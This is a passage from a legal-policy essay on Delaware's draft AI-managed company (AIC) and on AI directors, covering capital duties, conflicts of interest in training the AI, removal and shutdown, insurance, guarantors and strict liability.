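The draft would prevent an AIC from being used for Bayern's arrangement, because an AIC dissolves if it has no member. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which makes it harder for an AI to create a chain of companies it controls.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a ban would drive it offshore, beyond the reach of any court. With an AIC, people who deal with an AI agent would have a company to sue. Both writers have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run the programme, and Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it.

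The bill may change considerably. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November 2026. Quinn adds that many records submitted to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee must publish a final report, but outsiders might not be able to check it against the original records. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October.

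### Gaps in the draft

Under the draft, an AIC's debts belong to the company alone, but the duty to add capital could make the member pay for them anyway. The member must add capital whenever it is needed to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and creditors can enforce this duty. For example, an AIC might have $3 million in cash, $1 million in debts and a required minimum of $1 million. If a court orders it to pay $5 million in damages, its liabilities rise to $6 million. It then needs more than $7 million in assets, so the member must add just over $4 million.

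Read literally, the rule protects creditors well as long as the member has enough money to cover their claims. But the member may be a company with limited liability. If it has only $500,000 and the AIC has $3 million, creditors can collect at most $3.5 million, and any claims beyond that go unpaid. The committee would therefore have to examine both the member's and the AIC's finances throughout the test.

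The member also owes the AIC duties of care and loyalty, but only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a member that neglected the company would have to bring the claim against itself. Creditors can enforce the member's duty to add capital and can ask a court to dissolve the AIC, but the draft gives them no general right to enforce the member's other duties.

The draft is stricter about the AI's state of mind. It presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen, and that it knew any fact it could derive from its training. An AIC could not easily defend itself by arguing that software has no intentions. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes a similar approach by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would apply objective standards to them.

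### Who controls the AI

Enriques and Zetzsche argued in 2020 that technology would not remove conflicts of interest from companies. People would still choose the system, its goals and its data, so the conflicts would move to whoever made those choices. They warned against a "tech nirvana fallacy", the mistake of comparing flawed directors with a perfect technology that does not exist.

Their argument weakens Li's case that AI directors would be truly independent. An AI has no social ties to the chief executive, but its supplier may want the chief executive to renew the contract. A chief executive who liked buying companies would prefer a supplier whose system had opposed none of the last ten acquisitions to one whose system had opposed three. Li's rules on contract renewal would help only if someone other than the executives applied them. The chain could let its human non-executives or its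 shareholders choose the supplier.

The same problem arises under Delaware's draft. The member chooses the AI and may change its structure, abilities and training without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the system remains correct. The member could therefore influence the AI's decisions through its training while the AI remained the manager. Because the company has only one owner, this would not harm other shareholders, but it could harm creditors if the member trained the AI to take larger risks with their money.

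In a memberless LLC, nobody can change the program in this way unless the operating agreement allows it. The founder's choices, including any mistakes, then remain in force after the founder leaves. Fused management would concentrate even more power in whoever controls the system, because there would be no separate board to notice a change.

Enriques and Zetzsche do not show that AI directors must be worse than human ones. A company can record every change to an AI system's instructions and rerun an old decision to see what difference a change made, although someone independent has to examine the records. The company cannot run the same test on a human director who changed her mind after a private conversation with the chief executive.

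### Sanctions and removal

An AI director would also need substitutes for personal liability. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that nothing should run a firm if the law cannot subject it to duty and accountability. Li asks whether an AI can achieve what the law expects of a fiduciary, even if it does not meet every theoretical requirement. On that view, an AI that cannot feel guilt might still be acceptable if the law provided other ways to compensate victims and prevent careless decisions.

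*Outside Director Liability*, by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, found that outside directors of public companies had a very low risk of paying damages or legal costs with their own money, because the company or its insurance usually covered them. The well-known settlements at Enron and WorldCom were exceptions. Claimants would therefore lose little compensation if an AI replaced an outside director, provided that someone still paid for insurance.

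Deterrence is harder to replace. A director may fear a lawsuit or the loss of her reputation even if she never pays a cent. An AI fears neither, but its developer can test it and correct its faults. The law should therefore penalize those who can change the system, such as its supplier, and those who can decide whether to use it.

Removing an AI director is technically easy, and Delaware's draft requires applicants to show that they can shut their agent down. But the company could replace it with the same model under a new name. A disqualification would therefore have to cover the model and closely related versions, and a major update might need the same approval as a new director.

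### Insurance, guarantors and strict liability

Insurance could cover losses that an AI director has no money to pay for. Suppose an AI director's careless approval makes the chain overpay for a rival by €80 million, and a policy covers €50 million. The chain still loses €30 million, but it recovers more than it would from most human directors. If such a loss happened once in a hundred years, the insurer would have to charge at least €500,000 a year to cover its expected payments.

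It is hard to know how often it would happen, because insurers have decades of claims against human directors but almost none involving AI directors. *Brave New World*, an article on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability insurance, calls the AIC arguably an entirely new challenge for the industry. Delaware's draft allows insurance but does not require it.

Companies that use the same model could also make the same error at the same time. If the model overvalued a target by €80 million at each of 200 companies, the total loss would be €16 billion. Two hundred human boards would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same month. Insurers could limit this risk by capping the number of companies they cover for each model.

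**A human guarantor** would promise to pay for the AI's breaches of duty. This would give claimants a person to sue, much as French law does by requiring a human representative when a company sits on a board. But few people would accept liability for an €80 million mistake without the right to prevent it. A guarantor with a veto would have to examine each important decision, so the AI would become her adviser. Without a veto, she would be like the overseer who is blamed for a system she barely controls.

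The supplier would be a better guarantor because it may have enough money and can correct the model after an error. It would probably demand a cap on its liability and a high price. These terms would at least show how serious the supplier thought the risk was.

**Strict company liability** works best for outsiders. If the chain's AI director approved a discriminatory dismissal plan, the employees could claim compensation from the chain without proving which person had been careless. The company must be able to pay, as it must under the company liability that Hickman and Petrin suggest in place of mandatory oversight. The law would therefore need to require minimum capital or insurance.

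This liability does not cover the chain's own €80 million loss, since the chain cannot compensate itself. Its shareholders already bear the loss when careful directors make an unlucky decision. With an AI on the board, they would also bear losses from careless decisions, unless the supplier or an insurer had to pay.

Delaware's draft can rely on a single owner to add capital, but a listed company may have 50,000 shareholders, who bought their shares on the understanding that they could lose only what they invested. A law that allowed AI on such a company's board would need another source of money, most plausibly compulsory insurance and a guarantee from the AI's supplier. The supplier would then have good reason to demand control over how the board used its system, giving the human directors another conflict of interest to manage.
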